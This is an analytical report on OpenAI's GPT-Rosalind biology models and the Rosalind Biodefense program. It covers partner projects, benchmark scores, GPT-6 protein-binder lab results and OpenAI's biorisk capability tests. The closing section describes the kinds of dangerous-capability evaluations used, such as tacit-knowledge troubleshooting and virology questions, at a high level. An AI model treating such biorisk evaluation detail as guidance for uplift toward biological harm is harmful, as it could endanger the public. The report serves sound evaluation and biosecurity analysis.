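When OpenAI announced CEPI's access, it mentioned the mission and the Ebola outbreak but didn't say what CEPI would do with the model or quote anyone from CEPI. The announcement was the least detailed of the launch statements, though it concerned the most urgent problem.

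The outbreak got much worse over the summer. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026), dated September 16, gives more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 reported deaths. There was still no licensed vaccine 122 days after the World Health Organization declared an emergency, although CEPI was investing in five candidates.

It would be unfair to call that a failure of GPT-Rosalind. Scientists had known about the Bundibugyo virus for years, so it wasn't a new threat of the kind the mission describes, and OpenAI announced CEPI's access only after the outbreak had begun. A licensed vaccine would have counted as a success for the model only if someone could show what the model had contributed, since researchers may have chosen all five candidates without it.

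CEPI's September announcement does give an idea of the work on which such a model might help. The organization awarded $3.9 million to three projects:

- The Democratic Republic of the Congo's national biomedical research institute received $2.5 million to combine surveillance, laboratory, genetic and travel data in one system that tracks and forecasts the epidemic.
- Imperial College London received $1.1 million to model how the outbreak might develop, simulate vaccine trials and compare the value of different vaccine investments.
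- Makerere University in Uganda received $300,000 to model ring vaccination, in which health workers vaccinate the contacts of each patient and then the contacts of those contacts. Its researchers will also look for potential vaccine targets.

As described, these projects fit the kinds of work OpenAI wants to support. CEPI doesn't mention GPT-Rosalind in its descriptions of the three projects, but that is weak evidence that the teams weren't using it, since funders rarely list the software scientists will use. The teams may also have lacked access, because CEPI pays other institutions to do research and OpenAI approves organizations one at a time. Unless OpenAI made a special arrangement, CEPI's access probably didn't extend to a modeler in Kinshasa.

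The Congolese project also shows why a strong model might make only a modest difference. Its researchers need health workers to report cases promptly, laboratories to confirm them, and telephone or travel records to show where people go. A model can help clean up the data that arrives, but it can't supply missing reports from clinics.

### SecureBio's early-warning system

The OpenAI Foundation also funds biodefense outside the program. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* reports a $17.2 million grant from the foundation for the nonprofit's detection work. The piece doesn't mention GPT-Rosalind, so the grant doesn't make SecureBio a participant in Rosalind Biodefense.

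SecureBio sequences genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs to find pathogens that nobody was looking for. It worries that an engineered pathogen might not match any on a list of known ones, a concern Fourth Eon shares about screening DNA orders. SecureBio wants to use the grant to get usable results three days after collecting a sample, down from 14. It also plans to process an average of 80 billion pairs of DNA readings a week and to collect nasal swabs in three more cities.

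SecureBio says most of the time savings will come from "integration and operations work rather than new research". It plans to move samples faster, automate their preparation and reorganize its computing. SecureBio already runs an AI system that helps analyze suspicious findings, and a better model might improve that step. But cutting interpretation from an hour to a minute would make little difference if a sample spends four days in transit.

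Unlike the Rosalind partners' launch statements, SecureBio's plan gives a starting figure, a target and a deadline. In about a year, outsiders should be able to ask whether SecureBio has cut the time from 14 days to three. They would still need to know how many real outbreaks the faster system catches and how often it raises a false alarm. SecureBio does plan to test whether the system systematically misses any class of virus.

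### What a result would need

The partners' statements are still useful. Sundaram and Abel know their fields, and they considered the model worth trying. They also identified where they hoped it would help, which an outsider could not easily guess.

These statements can't establish how much the model helps. Abel spoke before his company's test, and OpenAI chose which remarks to publish. Partners with free access also have some reason to be polite. A partner who had used the model for six months could give better evidence, particularly by describing what it got wrong. But even that partner might credit the model for work the team would have finished just as quickly without it.

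To find that out, a partner has to compare similar work done with and without the model. Fourth Eon, for example, could assemble 400 old or mock orders for which specialists had already agreed on the right decision. It could randomly give each reviewer some orders with the model's assessment and some without, then record the wrong decisions and the time taken.

Dangerous orders are very rare, which makes screening hard to test. Suppose the test set contains 20 of them and reviewers using the model catch all 20. A system that misses nearly 14 percent of such orders would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same. To lower that miss rate from 14 percent to 1 percent, Fourth Eon would need about 300 dangerous test orders without a single miss. A small pilot could therefore show that the model saves time long before it could show whether it is safe to trust.

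Monrad and colleagues suggest a tougher test, in which specialists play the attacker in realistic "red-teaming" exercises. They want 90 percent of DNA providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in these exercises, which would test the whole company, including its customer checks and reviewers who may be tired. A provider could pass without GPT-Rosalind, so a partner that wanted to measure the model's contribution would have to run the exercise with and without it.

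The partner's choice of comparison also matters. If GPT-Rosalind beats a reviewer working alone, AI is probably useful for the job, but one of OpenAI's ordinary models might do just as well. Testing no AI, an ordinary model and GPT-Rosalind would be much more informative about whether biodefense teams gain anything from special access. The partner should also say which version of GPT-Rosalind it tested.

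Fourth Eon would have good reason to keep a detailed list of its misses private. Monrad and colleagues also want disclosures to leave attackers unsure which DNA providers might let an order through. But Fourth Eon could publish the size of the test, the overall error rates and the time saved, and let a trusted outside laboratory check the rest.

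## Benchmark tests of usefulness for research

Until a partner publishes results of that kind, the best numbers on GPT-Rosalind's usefulness come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a set way. In June 2026, OpenAI reported results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on four of them. The model scored higher on all four than GPT-5.5, the general model OpenAI had started from, by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points. None of the four tests is specifically about biodefense.

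### What the tests ask

The medicinal chemistry test, MedChemBench, covers the work of turning a molecule into a drug. A model has to read drawings of chemical structures, work out how changing part of a molecule changes its effect, and predict whether a compound will be potent, toxic or well absorbed. It also has to decide which compounds to pursue and plan how to make them from simpler chemicals. OpenAI didn't say in June how many questions the test has or how answers are graded.

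*GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) tests data analysis, mostly in genetics. The model gets a short question, messy data files and ordinary scientific software, but no hints about method. It has to produce a numerical answer, which counts as right if it falls within a set tolerance. Li and Ho simulated the data for all 103 problems so that they would know the right answers.

In one problem, 520 people were invited to a study, and the model must find the genetic variant most strongly linked to their LDL cholesterol. Some take statins, which lower the measured level. The people who came back for a blood test tended to have high cholesterol, so they don't represent the whole group. Two of the variants also have faulty data. A model that accounts for the statins and the skewed attendance but misses the faulty variants gets no credit.

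The typical GeneBench problem has six such decision points. Li and Ho found that models often detected a problem but failed to act on it. In one case, GPT-5.4 detected that the data gave a variant's effect in the wrong direction and corrected it during the calculation, but reported the uncorrected direction in its answer.

*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, is broader, with 750 tasks collected from 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience. The tasks range from interpreting data to designing experiments and explaining findings, and about half come with files such as images, spreadsheets or DNA sequences. The model may browse the web, but it gets one attempt and can't ask questions. The scientists wrote a scoring guide for each task, with 25 criteria on average, and a model passes if it earns 70 percent of the points.

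OpenAI published a sample task in which a company is preparing to meet U.S. drug regulators about a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. The company wants to know where its evidence is weak. The grading guide gives 24 points for spotting flaws in how the company measured the new protein, 22 for explaining why more protein might not help patients, and 19 for problems with the biopsies and the children's ages. A model that got full marks on only these three would score 65 out of 100 and fail.

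The fourth test, Labwork Bench, tests whether a model can predict how a change to a real laboratory procedure would affect the result. A scientist might need to know this to rescue a failed experiment or improve one that already works. OpenAI keeps the data private and gave no sample question or task count when it introduced the test.

### The June scores

The table shows OpenAI's results. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Models generally produce many tokens while working toward an answer.

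| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gain in points | Average output tokens, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | 27.5% | 25.1% | 2.4 | 27,134 and 29,232 |
| GeneBench | 21.6% | 20.4% | 1.2 | 16,721 and 24,270 |
| LifeSciBench | 63.4% | 58.8% | 4.6 | 34,439 and 33,351 |
| Labwork Bench | 63.2% | 55.8% | 7.4 | 45,391 and 47,951 |

If OpenAI used the same 103 GeneBench problems as in April, the 1.2-point gain is only about one extra problem. OpenAI gave no margins of error, but if each model had tried each problem once, the margin on the difference would be roughly 11 points either way for GeneBench and five for LifeSciBench, which has 750 tasks. The real margins are probably smaller, because both models faced the same tasks and OpenAI may have run each task many times, as Li and Ho did. Still, the GeneBench result is compatible with no improvement.

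The four results are a bit more convincing together than individually. If the models were equally good and the tests were independent, the specialized model would score higher on all four about one time in 16.

A scientist might get a bigger improvement by raising the reasoning setting on GPT-5.5 than by switching to GPT-Rosalind. In April, Li and Ho reported that GPT-5.5 solved 22.2 percent of GeneBench at its second-highest reasoning setting and 25.0 percent at its highest. Both scores are above the 21.6 percent that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 got in June. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses much more computing power, reached 33.2 percent. OpenAI didn't say which reasoning setting it used for the June comparison, so it's hard to know how GPT-Rosalind would have scored at the same settings.

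The LifeSciBench scores in the system card also don't match those OpenAI published two weeks later. *LifeSciBench* reports pass rates of 36.1 percent for GPT-Rosalind and 25.7 percent for GPT-5.5, which are much lower than the card's scores, and the gap between the models is more than twice as wide. The card's scores don't match the average partial credit reported by Liu and colleagues either, which was 57.6 and 51.9 percent. OpenAI may have changed the tasks, the grading or the model settings. GPT-Rosalind does better in both versions, by about five to ten points.

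### Newer models

In October, OpenAI again tested medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied life sciences, this time with GPT-Rosalind-6. Its addendum on that model has no section on Labwork Bench, the test on which GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had made its largest gain in June. A week later, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a different laboratory test, BioBasicsBench, with 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data. The June scores apply only to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and the newer model could be much better.

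OpenAI's general models have also improved since June. The company released a public version of MedChemBench on November 20, alongside its *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026), the public version has 99 cases drawn from 117 papers and patents. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model, earned 84.5 percent of the available credit, the highest score among the systems listed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older general model, earned 58.2 percent.

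The 84.5 percent score is not comparable with GPT-Rosalind-5.5's 27.5 percent because the June figure counts only tasks the model got right, while the November figure includes partial credit. The questions may also differ. But the 26-point difference between the two general models is large enough to suggest that a newer general model may help a chemist more than specialized training on an older one. A biodefense team that still has GPT-Rosalind-5.5 should probably try it alongside a newer general model.

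The November results also show that these abilities are uneven. *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Astra earned 95.4 percent of the credit for assembling molecular structures but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties. Drug researchers arguably need the most help choosing compounds, because every poor candidate uses up laboratory time.

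### Fewer tokens, mostly

OpenAI promoted GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as more efficient as well as more capable. On GeneBench, it used an average of 7,549 fewer tokens than GPT-5.5, a reduction of 31 percent. It used about 7 percent fewer on MedChemBench and 5 percent fewer on Labwork Bench, but about 3 percent more on LifeSciBench.

GPT-Rosalind used fewer tokens on the three tests for which OpenAI gave savings in its announcement, but not on LifeSciBench. OpenAI left the LifeSciBench token counts out of the announcement and put them in the system card. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) incorrectly reported that the model used fewer tokens "in every case".

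In early December, OpenAI was advertising a 53.7 percent "increase in performance per token" on GeneBench. This figure comes from dividing each model's June score by its token count and comparing the ratios. Most of the increase comes from shorter output, since the score rose by only 1.2 points. The same calculation gives a 4.42 percent increase on LifeSciBench, where the model used more tokens but its score rose by a larger percentage. All four figures on the product page match the June results, so OpenAI was still advertising the older model's scores five weeks after its safety report on GPT-Rosalind-6.

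On GeneBench, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 used about 77,000 tokens per correct answer, compared with 119,000 for GPT-5.5. Using fewer tokens should make work faster and lower bills for customers who pay by the token. Participants in Rosalind Biodefense don't pay, so the main benefit for them would be speed.

Checking the answers is likely to cost far more than the tokens. Li and Ho estimate that an expert would need 10 to 40 hours for a typical GeneBench problem, while one attempt by a model costs well under a dollar. But nearly four in five of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's answers were wrong, and a scientist with a real dataset has no answer key. If she needs five hours to check each answer, a 31 percent saving on tokens will barely reduce the total cost.

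### OpenAI as examiner

OpenAI designed all four tests and graded its own models on them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and tell readers to consider it when interpreting the results. As a precaution, they had outside scientists write the tasks and 453 others review them. More than 96 percent of the reviewers agreed that the tasks were realistic and useful. The paper also compares GPT-Rosalind with two rivals, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3. Gemini passed 23.6 percent of the tasks, close to GPT-5.5's rate, and was the best model on 214 of them.

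OpenAI uses LifeSciBench to guide its work on GPT-Rosalind. Even if it never trains the model on the test questions, it may improve the skills the test measures faster than other skills.

The largest gain in the table is on Labwork Bench, but it is also the hardest to verify because the questions are private. Outsiders can't check whether they are realistic or whether OpenAI graded the answers fairly. Keeping the questions private does prevent a model from doing well because it saw the answers during training. OpenAI couldn't rule this out for the public MedChemBench, which draws on published papers.

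In *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), OpenAI announced a harder successor to GeneBench. It published 10 of the 129 problems and promised to give 50 to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, for independent testing. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7 percent of the full set.

Outsiders have also built tests that could serve as a check on OpenAI's. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) has 149 questions about laboratory procedures, each reviewed by at least two scientists with doctorates. *K-Bench* (2026), another outside benchmark, attributes BenchBench-Protocol to the software company Benchling and notes that it draws on changes scientists made to published procedures, which makes it a natural comparison for Labwork Bench. For genomics, *BixBench3* (2026) requires a model to reconstruct the analyses in 20 published studies from an average of 67 gigabytes of raw data. Unlike GeneBench, it uses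 real data, though real data often allow more than one reasonable analysis.

No independent GPT-Rosalind score on any of these tests had appeared by early December, probably in part because researchers need OpenAI's approval to use the model.

### From drug discovery to outbreaks

Even perfectly reliable scores would be more informative for some biodefense projects than others. MedChemBench is much more relevant to a team designing an antiviral pill than to one working on a vaccine. LifeSciBench is probably the best guide for Livermore and APL, because it includes protein engineering and experimental design.

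The benchmark also points to weaknesses that matter for biodefense, much of which depends on large files and exact sequences. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1 percent of the text-only tasks but 28.1 percent of those with files or web links. The model passed 24.0 percent of the tasks that required an exact sequence or structure as the answer. It barely improved on GPT-5.5 at designing DNA constructs, such as a gene assembled for an experiment.

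The results are more mixed for Fourth Eon. Screening a DNA order mostly means interpreting a sequence, so the low score for writing sequences may not apply. GPT-Rosalind made some of its biggest gains in explaining biological mechanisms, and it scored 44.8 percent on tasks that required handling uncertainty, compared with 29.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Those skills would help with a written threat assessment, but LifeSciBench doesn't measure how often the model would misclassify a dangerous order as harmless.

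None of the four tests directly measures outbreak modeling. GeneBench's cholesterol problem tests a related skill, correcting for a skewed sample, because the people who came back for a blood test weren't typical of the group. In an Ebola outbreak, the sickest patients may be the most likely to reach a clinic, so a simple count would make the disease look deadlier than it is. A model that can correct for one kind of skewed sample might also correct for the other. But an outbreak analyst also has to deal with late reports, figures that change daily, and people who change their behavior out of fear.

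The closest test for surveillance is probably *BioAgent Bench* (2026), an outside benchmark that includes metagenomics, the analysis of all the genetic material in a sample. One category deals specifically with viruses. SecureBio's wastewater team would need that skill, along with speed and few false alarms.

OpenAI could build a better test of defensive work with the method Li and Ho used for GeneBench. It could simulate an outbreak with a known rate of spread, hide some cases, delay some reports, and ask several models to forecast the following month. For DNA screening, it could start from the NIST benchmarks that Hopkins recommends.

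A test like that should also count refusals, which OpenAI left out of its June results. Some defenders could benefit more from GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refusing less often than from a few extra points on a benchmark.

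## Laboratory experiments with OpenAI models

In a few projects, OpenAI has had a laboratory make and test what its models proposed. Such tests can show whether a new molecule works, which a benchmark can't do because it only compares a model's answers with the expected ones. The experiments described here used OpenAI's general models, GPT-5 and the GPT-6 family, and were not part of Rosalind Biodefense. They are relevant to the program because teams developing vaccines or antibody drugs also have to design proteins, make them and find out what they do.

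### Cheaper protein with GPT-5

OpenAI's May announcement linked to an earlier study, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, which the company did with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm that runs automated laboratories. Cell-free synthesis makes protein in a mixture containing machinery taken from cells, without growing living cells. The cost depends on the ingredients and how much protein the mixture produces.

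GPT-5 chose the mixtures to try. Ginkgo's robots prepared them and measured the protein, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. After six rounds, the cost of producing the protein had fallen by 40 percent.

Joy Jiao, who leads life-sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem", because solutions are hard both to find and to check. The team made checking easier by choosing an engineered jellyfish protein that glows green, but most useful proteins don't glow. When the team tried 12 other proteins, a common laboratory test detected only six of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. People also had to handle the chemicals and help improve the procedures. One plate contained only two sugars and made no protein because of a coding error in converting units.

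OpenAI had already reported a similar result in *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), in which GPT-5 made a method for copying DNA 79 times more efficient. In both studies, the model improved a known procedure and received a clear numerical result each time. Countermeasure projects include much work of this kind, but they also require finding the right molecule.

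### How one protein binds another

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Two proteins bind, or stick together, when their surfaces fit and the touching parts attract each other chemically. For example, a positively charged patch on one may sit against a negatively charged patch on the other.

Many medicines work by binding to a target and blocking it. A virus usually has to attach to a protein on a human cell before it can enter, so a drug that covers the part of the virus that attaches may keep it out. How strongly the drug binds also matters, because one that falls off after a second may not block much.

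Antibodies are the best-known binding proteins. Protein designers also make "minibinders", which are much smaller proteins built to attach to a chosen spot.

### The GPT-6 experiments

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 models could design the shapes and sequences of proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. Onava, a company that develops antibody drugs, made the proteins and tested whether they bound. The table gives the laboratory results.

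| Experiment | What the model designed | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Minibinders for five targets | The protein's shape | 35 of 322 (10.9%) |
| New versions of known structures | The amino-acid sequence | 85% for the target MDM2, 62% for VEGF-A |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | The sequence of the loops | 128 of 182 (70%) |
| New versions of fragments from five antibody drugs | The amino-acid sequence | 179 of 272 (66%) |

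For the minibinders, OpenAI gave a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five human proteins. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the model's work on one of them, an immune-system protein called IL-7Rα. The model first proposed how a small protein might touch the target, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that contact. Researchers could also ask in plain language for a protein that attached at a certain place or had a certain number of coils.

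Specialist programs then chose the amino-acid sequence for each shape (SolubleMPNN) and screened out designs that looked unlikely to work (Boltz-2 and ESMFold2). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, names all three programs but also describes the campaign as run without a specialized biology model "in the loop". It would be more accurate to say that GPT-6.2 drew the shapes without one.

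All five targets produced at least one hit, but the counts varied widely. IL-17A accounted for 18 of the 35 hits, VEGF-A for eight, PD-L1 for five, IL-7Rα for three and TrkA for one. If Onava tested about 64 designs per target, the hit rate ranged from 28 percent for IL-17A to under 2 percent for TrkA. The average of 10.9 percent is therefore a poor guide to the hit rate for a sixth target.

凤凰网 compares that average with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist program for designing protein shapes. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different sets of targets and may have counted hits differently. The gap may also matter less than it seems. If each design has an independent 10.9 percent chance of binding, a laboratory needs to test 26 designs to be 95 percent sure of at least one hit, compared with 15 at a 19 percent chance. Most laboratories could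 manage 11 extra tests. For a target as difficult as TrkA, though, a laboratory would need to test nearly 200 designs.

The reliability of the hits depends on Onava's controls. A good test includes a protein that should bind, one that shouldn't, and a check that the new designs don't stick to everything. Faisal doesn't describe the controls, and neither does oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of the results. If the test wrongly counted 1% of nonbinding designs as hits, about three of the 35 would be false, and the single hit for TrkA could easily be one of them. But that error rate wouldn't explain the 18 hits for IL-17A.

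### Rewriting proteins that already work

Success rates were much higher when the model started from a known structure. In one set of tests, it received the shape of a protein and had to write a new amino-acid sequence that would fold into that shape and still bind. In the antibody tests, it rewrote parts of antibodies, including the loops that touch the target. According to Faisal, the 182 loop designs targeted IL-4Rα and the 272 fragments targeted PD-1 or PD-L1.

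These tasks are easier because they start from a shape that already binds. How impressive the results are depends on how much the model changed. If it replaced one amino acid in a loop, most of the new versions would probably bind anyway, but 70 percent would be remarkable if it replaced nearly all of them. A fair comparison would be with random changes of the same size, or with the same number of designs from a specialist program.

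For biodefense, the antibody work may be more useful than the minibinders. By early 2023, the U.S. drug regulator had stopped the use of every antibody drug that targeted the coronavirus because new variants escaped them. A model that could quickly repair such drugs would be valuable, and Livermore's design work has a similar aim. But OpenAI tested an easier task. The rewritten antibodies had to keep binding to an unchanged target, while a drug maker responding to a new variant has to restore binding that has already been lost.

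The laboratory work also doesn't demonstrate protein design from start to finish, as oaoage points out. GPT-6.2 designed new shapes for the minibinders, but SolubleMPNN wrote their sequences. When the GPT-6 models wrote sequences themselves, they started from existing structures. Each step worked at least some of the time.

### What the models did only on a computer

OpenAI also tested its models on 14 kinds of protein task without making any proteins in the lab. On MotifBench, a model has to design a new protein around a fragment while keeping the fragment's shape fixed. Vaccine designers do this to show the immune system one piece of a virus in the right position. OpenAI's best internal model succeeded with 43.7 percent of its designs, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion.

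GPT-6.2 got 93 percent right on one test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, a task relevant to antiviral pills. The specialist program DiffDock-L got 50 percent. OpenAI warns that its models may have memorized some of the answers, because the structures in the tests were public. Memorization would help less with a newly discovered virus.

The models were weakest at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best internal model averaged 0.38 and ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. That would be a handicap at the start of an outbreak, because the minibinder method starts from a three-dimensional structure. Scientists can often get a new virus's protein sequences within days by reading its genes, but until someone measured the structure in a laboratory, the team would have to get it from a specialist program.

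### From a binder to a countermeasure

The targets were human proteins, mostly ones that matter in cancer or inflammation, and none came from a pathogen. Drug companies have studied several of them for decades. A team that wants to block a virus will usually need a binder for the virus itself, though a drug that acts on a human protein can also help patients with an infection, for instance by calming a dangerous immune reaction.

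Suppose a team has one for the Bundibugyo virus, the cause of the 2026 Ebola outbreak. It still has a long way to go.

The team first has to test whether the binder blocks infection, because a protein can attach firmly to a virus at a spot that isn't needed for infection. The team would mix the binder with the virus and measure whether fewer cells become infected, then try the binder in animals. It would also measure how strongly the binder attaches. Faisal writes that OpenAI published no measurements of binding strength and no data on potency.

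OpenAI lists tests of useful function as one of its next steps, and its partner, Onava, seems well placed to do them. Onava's *Biology meets artificial and human intelligence for next-generation therapeutics* advertises tests that find "functional candidates that binding-only approaches miss", including tests of whether an antibody neutralizes its target or kills cells. This is marketing, but the scientific point is sound.

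The binder must next be tested for safety, because it might also attach to a healthy human protein, damage an organ or set off an immune reaction against itself. The immune system can treat small designed proteins as foreign, and the kidneys may clear them so fast that a patient needs frequent doses. Some of these problems appear in cell tests or animals, but others appear only in people.

The team then needs to manufacture the binder. A laboratory test may use a tiny amount, but an outbreak could require kilograms, and every batch has to be pure, sterile and consistent. The protein also has to survive storage and transport, preferably without a freezer if it is going to rural clinics in Congo. GPT-5's cheaper mixtures might help a laboratory make candidates for testing, but they don't show that a factory could make a medicine more cheaply, since most protein drugs are made in living cells.

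Human trials usually start by testing safety and dosing in a small group and end by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, or the new drug with an existing one, in a larger group. During an Ebola outbreak, doctors can run that comparison if they can reach enough patients before it ends. For a threat such as anthrax, there may be no patients, and nobody can ethically infect volunteers. U.S. rules then allow approval based on effectiveness in animals and safety in people. U.S. regulators approved the antibody raxibacumab for inhaled anthrax this way in 2012.

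Finally, a regulator reviews all the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug. In an emergency it may authorize use earlier, with less evidence, but it still needs data on safety and manufacturing.

The GPT-6 experiments cover only the start of this path, the search for something that binds. That step is worth speeding up, particularly if a team can then try many more ideas. But as with Livermore's project, the larger gain would come from better candidates, in this case ones less likely to fail in animals or people. OpenAI's binding tests can't measure how likely a candidate is to fail there.

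### What a restricted model adds

OpenAI's results could weaken the case for Rosalind Biodefense. If a general model can design proteins, a defender may not need special access to GPT-Rosalind.

OpenAI compared GPT-6 models with RFdiffusion and ESMFold2, which are specialist programs built to work with proteins. GPT-Rosalind is a language model that OpenAI built partly to run programs like those, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would do better or worse. If GPT-Rosalind-6 is built on GPT-6, as its name suggests, it probably shares many of GPT-6's abilities.

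The narrow programs are still very good. Biohub, a nonprofit research organization, reports that scientists used ESMFold2 to design binders for five targets important in cancer and immunology, with a computer search that took days. In laboratory tests, the binders were strong, specific and stable, which is more than OpenAI has reported for its minibinders. In October, UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced an open-source design model that it says surpasses its predecessors.

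Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had its general model Claude run such tools. Claude produced binders for 14 of 15 targets, and 354 of its 1,320 designs bound, or about 27 percent, according to Wilke's *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (2026). Adaptyv, the company that tested the proteins, didn't know which version of Claude had designed each one. The result suggests that a biodefense team should use a general model and specialist tools together, though the higher rate doesn't prove that Anthropic's method is better than OpenAI's, because the two companies used different targets.

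In *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, Horsman (2026) credits much of Claude's success to those tools and to a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to run a design project. The prompt covered which tools to use, how designs tend to fail and which scores to trust. He puts the computing at 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and guesses that the laboratory tests cost another $100,000 or more. Free use of GPT-Rosalind would not cover either expense. A small nonprofit might get further with a cheaper model and money for laboratory tests than with the best model and no way to test its designs.

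GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also refuses fewer requests than general models do, which would most help protein designers trying to block a dangerous virus or toxin. A general model may well refuse to help them, but it would probably not refuse a request for a protein that binds PD-L1, a common target of cancer drugs.

OpenAI could also offer defenders a stronger model than the public gets. The internal model that beat RFdiffusion on MotifBench is for research, and oaoage found no mention of a release. OpenAI has promised future models to the program's participants. If these included a model like that one, and participants got it first, they would have a clear technical advantage over people using OpenAI's public models.

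## Tests of dangerous capability

Before OpenAI releases a model, it also tests how much the model could help someone cause serious harm with biology. Based on these tests, OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High in June, one level below Critical.

### What High and Critical mean

A model counts as High in biology if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", as OpenAI put it when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The company said then that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but applied the rating as a precaution. A High rating can therefore simply mean that OpenAI is no longer confident that a model falls below this threshold.

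OpenAI reserves Critical for a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or one that could make a biological threat from start to finish, using connected laboratory equipment, without human intervention. High roughly describes a model that could give beginners the knowledge experts already have.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is GPT-5.5 with more training in biology, and OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.5 as High, so a lower rating would have been odd. OpenAI reports that the new model fell below the Critical threshold but doesn't argue this separately. The best support in the system card comes from two tests of biological design, where the model scored far below the levels OpenAI had set as worrying. OpenAI gives no such level for the other four tests, so the High rating looks like a judgment about the results as a whole.

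### The six tests

The table shows how GPT-Rosalind-5.5 compared with GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's six biological tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Fix an error in a published laboratory procedure | 36.4% | 37.3% | −0.9 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fix an error in an unpublished procedure | 53.31% | 44.1% | +9.2 |
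| Biorisk knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological threats | 81.1% | 78.3% | +2.8 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Choose all the right explanations and fixes for a failed experiment | 51.2% | 53.7% | −2.5 |
| Protein binding | Pick out the one protein in five that really binds | 3.13% | 0.4% | +2.7 |
| DNA design | Design a better DNA sequence than a free program does | 13.64% | 13.82% | −0.2 |

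The first four rows mostly concern knowledge that a novice would lack. Some of it is "tacit", meaning that scientists pick it up in the lab and rarely write it down. To test this, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to describe procedures they had used. The scientists then wrote three questions about each of 52 procedures. In each question, someone makes a realistic mistake and the experiment fails. The procedures aren't online, so a model can't do well by recalling them. ProtocolQA uses well-known published procedures and more obvious errors.

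OpenAI wrote the biorisk questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. OpenAI scored each model on the consensus of 32 attempts, which usually gives a higher figure than a single attempt. The 81.1 percent score therefore isn't comparable with the others in the table.

The protein test is much harder. The model gets five similar proteins that a specialist program rated as likely to bind to a target, and has to pick the one that did in the laboratory. OpenAI set 50 percent as the level for concern. It reasons that biological projects have many steps and that errors compound, so a model that usually fails at one step can hold up the whole project. In a hypothetical ten-step project, someone who succeeds at each step half the time would get through all ten on the first try about once in 1,000 projects. With a 90 percent success rate at each step, they would do so about one time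 in three.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 3.13 percent, even though OpenAI gave it four attempts at each problem. Someone who knew that exactly one protein worked could get 20 percent by guessing once. The model could barely do the task, though it was harder because OpenAI didn't tell the model how many proteins worked.

OpenAI tested whether the model could design DNA sequences better than a simple, free program that anyone can download. It set the threshold for concern at winning 80 percent of the time, and the model won less than 14 percent.

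### Three lower scores

OpenAI writes that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology troubleshooting. Its tables show that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also scored slightly lower on ProtocolQA and DNA design. OpenAI presumably counted those as ties, which is reasonable. On the DNA test's 550 prompts, the scores correspond to 75 wins for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and 76 for GPT-5.5.

ProtocolQA has 108 questions. If each is an independent trial, the standard error of a score (roughly, how far it would typically move with a different set of similar questions) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, that is √(0.364 × 0.636 / 108), or about 4.6 points. GPT-5.5's score has about the same standard error, so the standard error of the gap between the two scores is about 6.6 points. Two equally good models would differ by 0.9 points or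 more about nine times in ten.

The 2.5-point gap in virology may also be due to chance. OpenAI took those questions from SecureBio but didn't say how many there were. If there were as many as in SecureBio's own virology test, which has 322, the standard error of the gap would be nearly 4 points.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 led by 9.2 points on TroubleshootingBench. With 156 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points, so two equally good models would show a gap of 9.2 points or more about one time in ten. But OpenAI ran six tests, and if the models were equally good at everything, at least one of the six would show a gap this unlikely nearly half the time.

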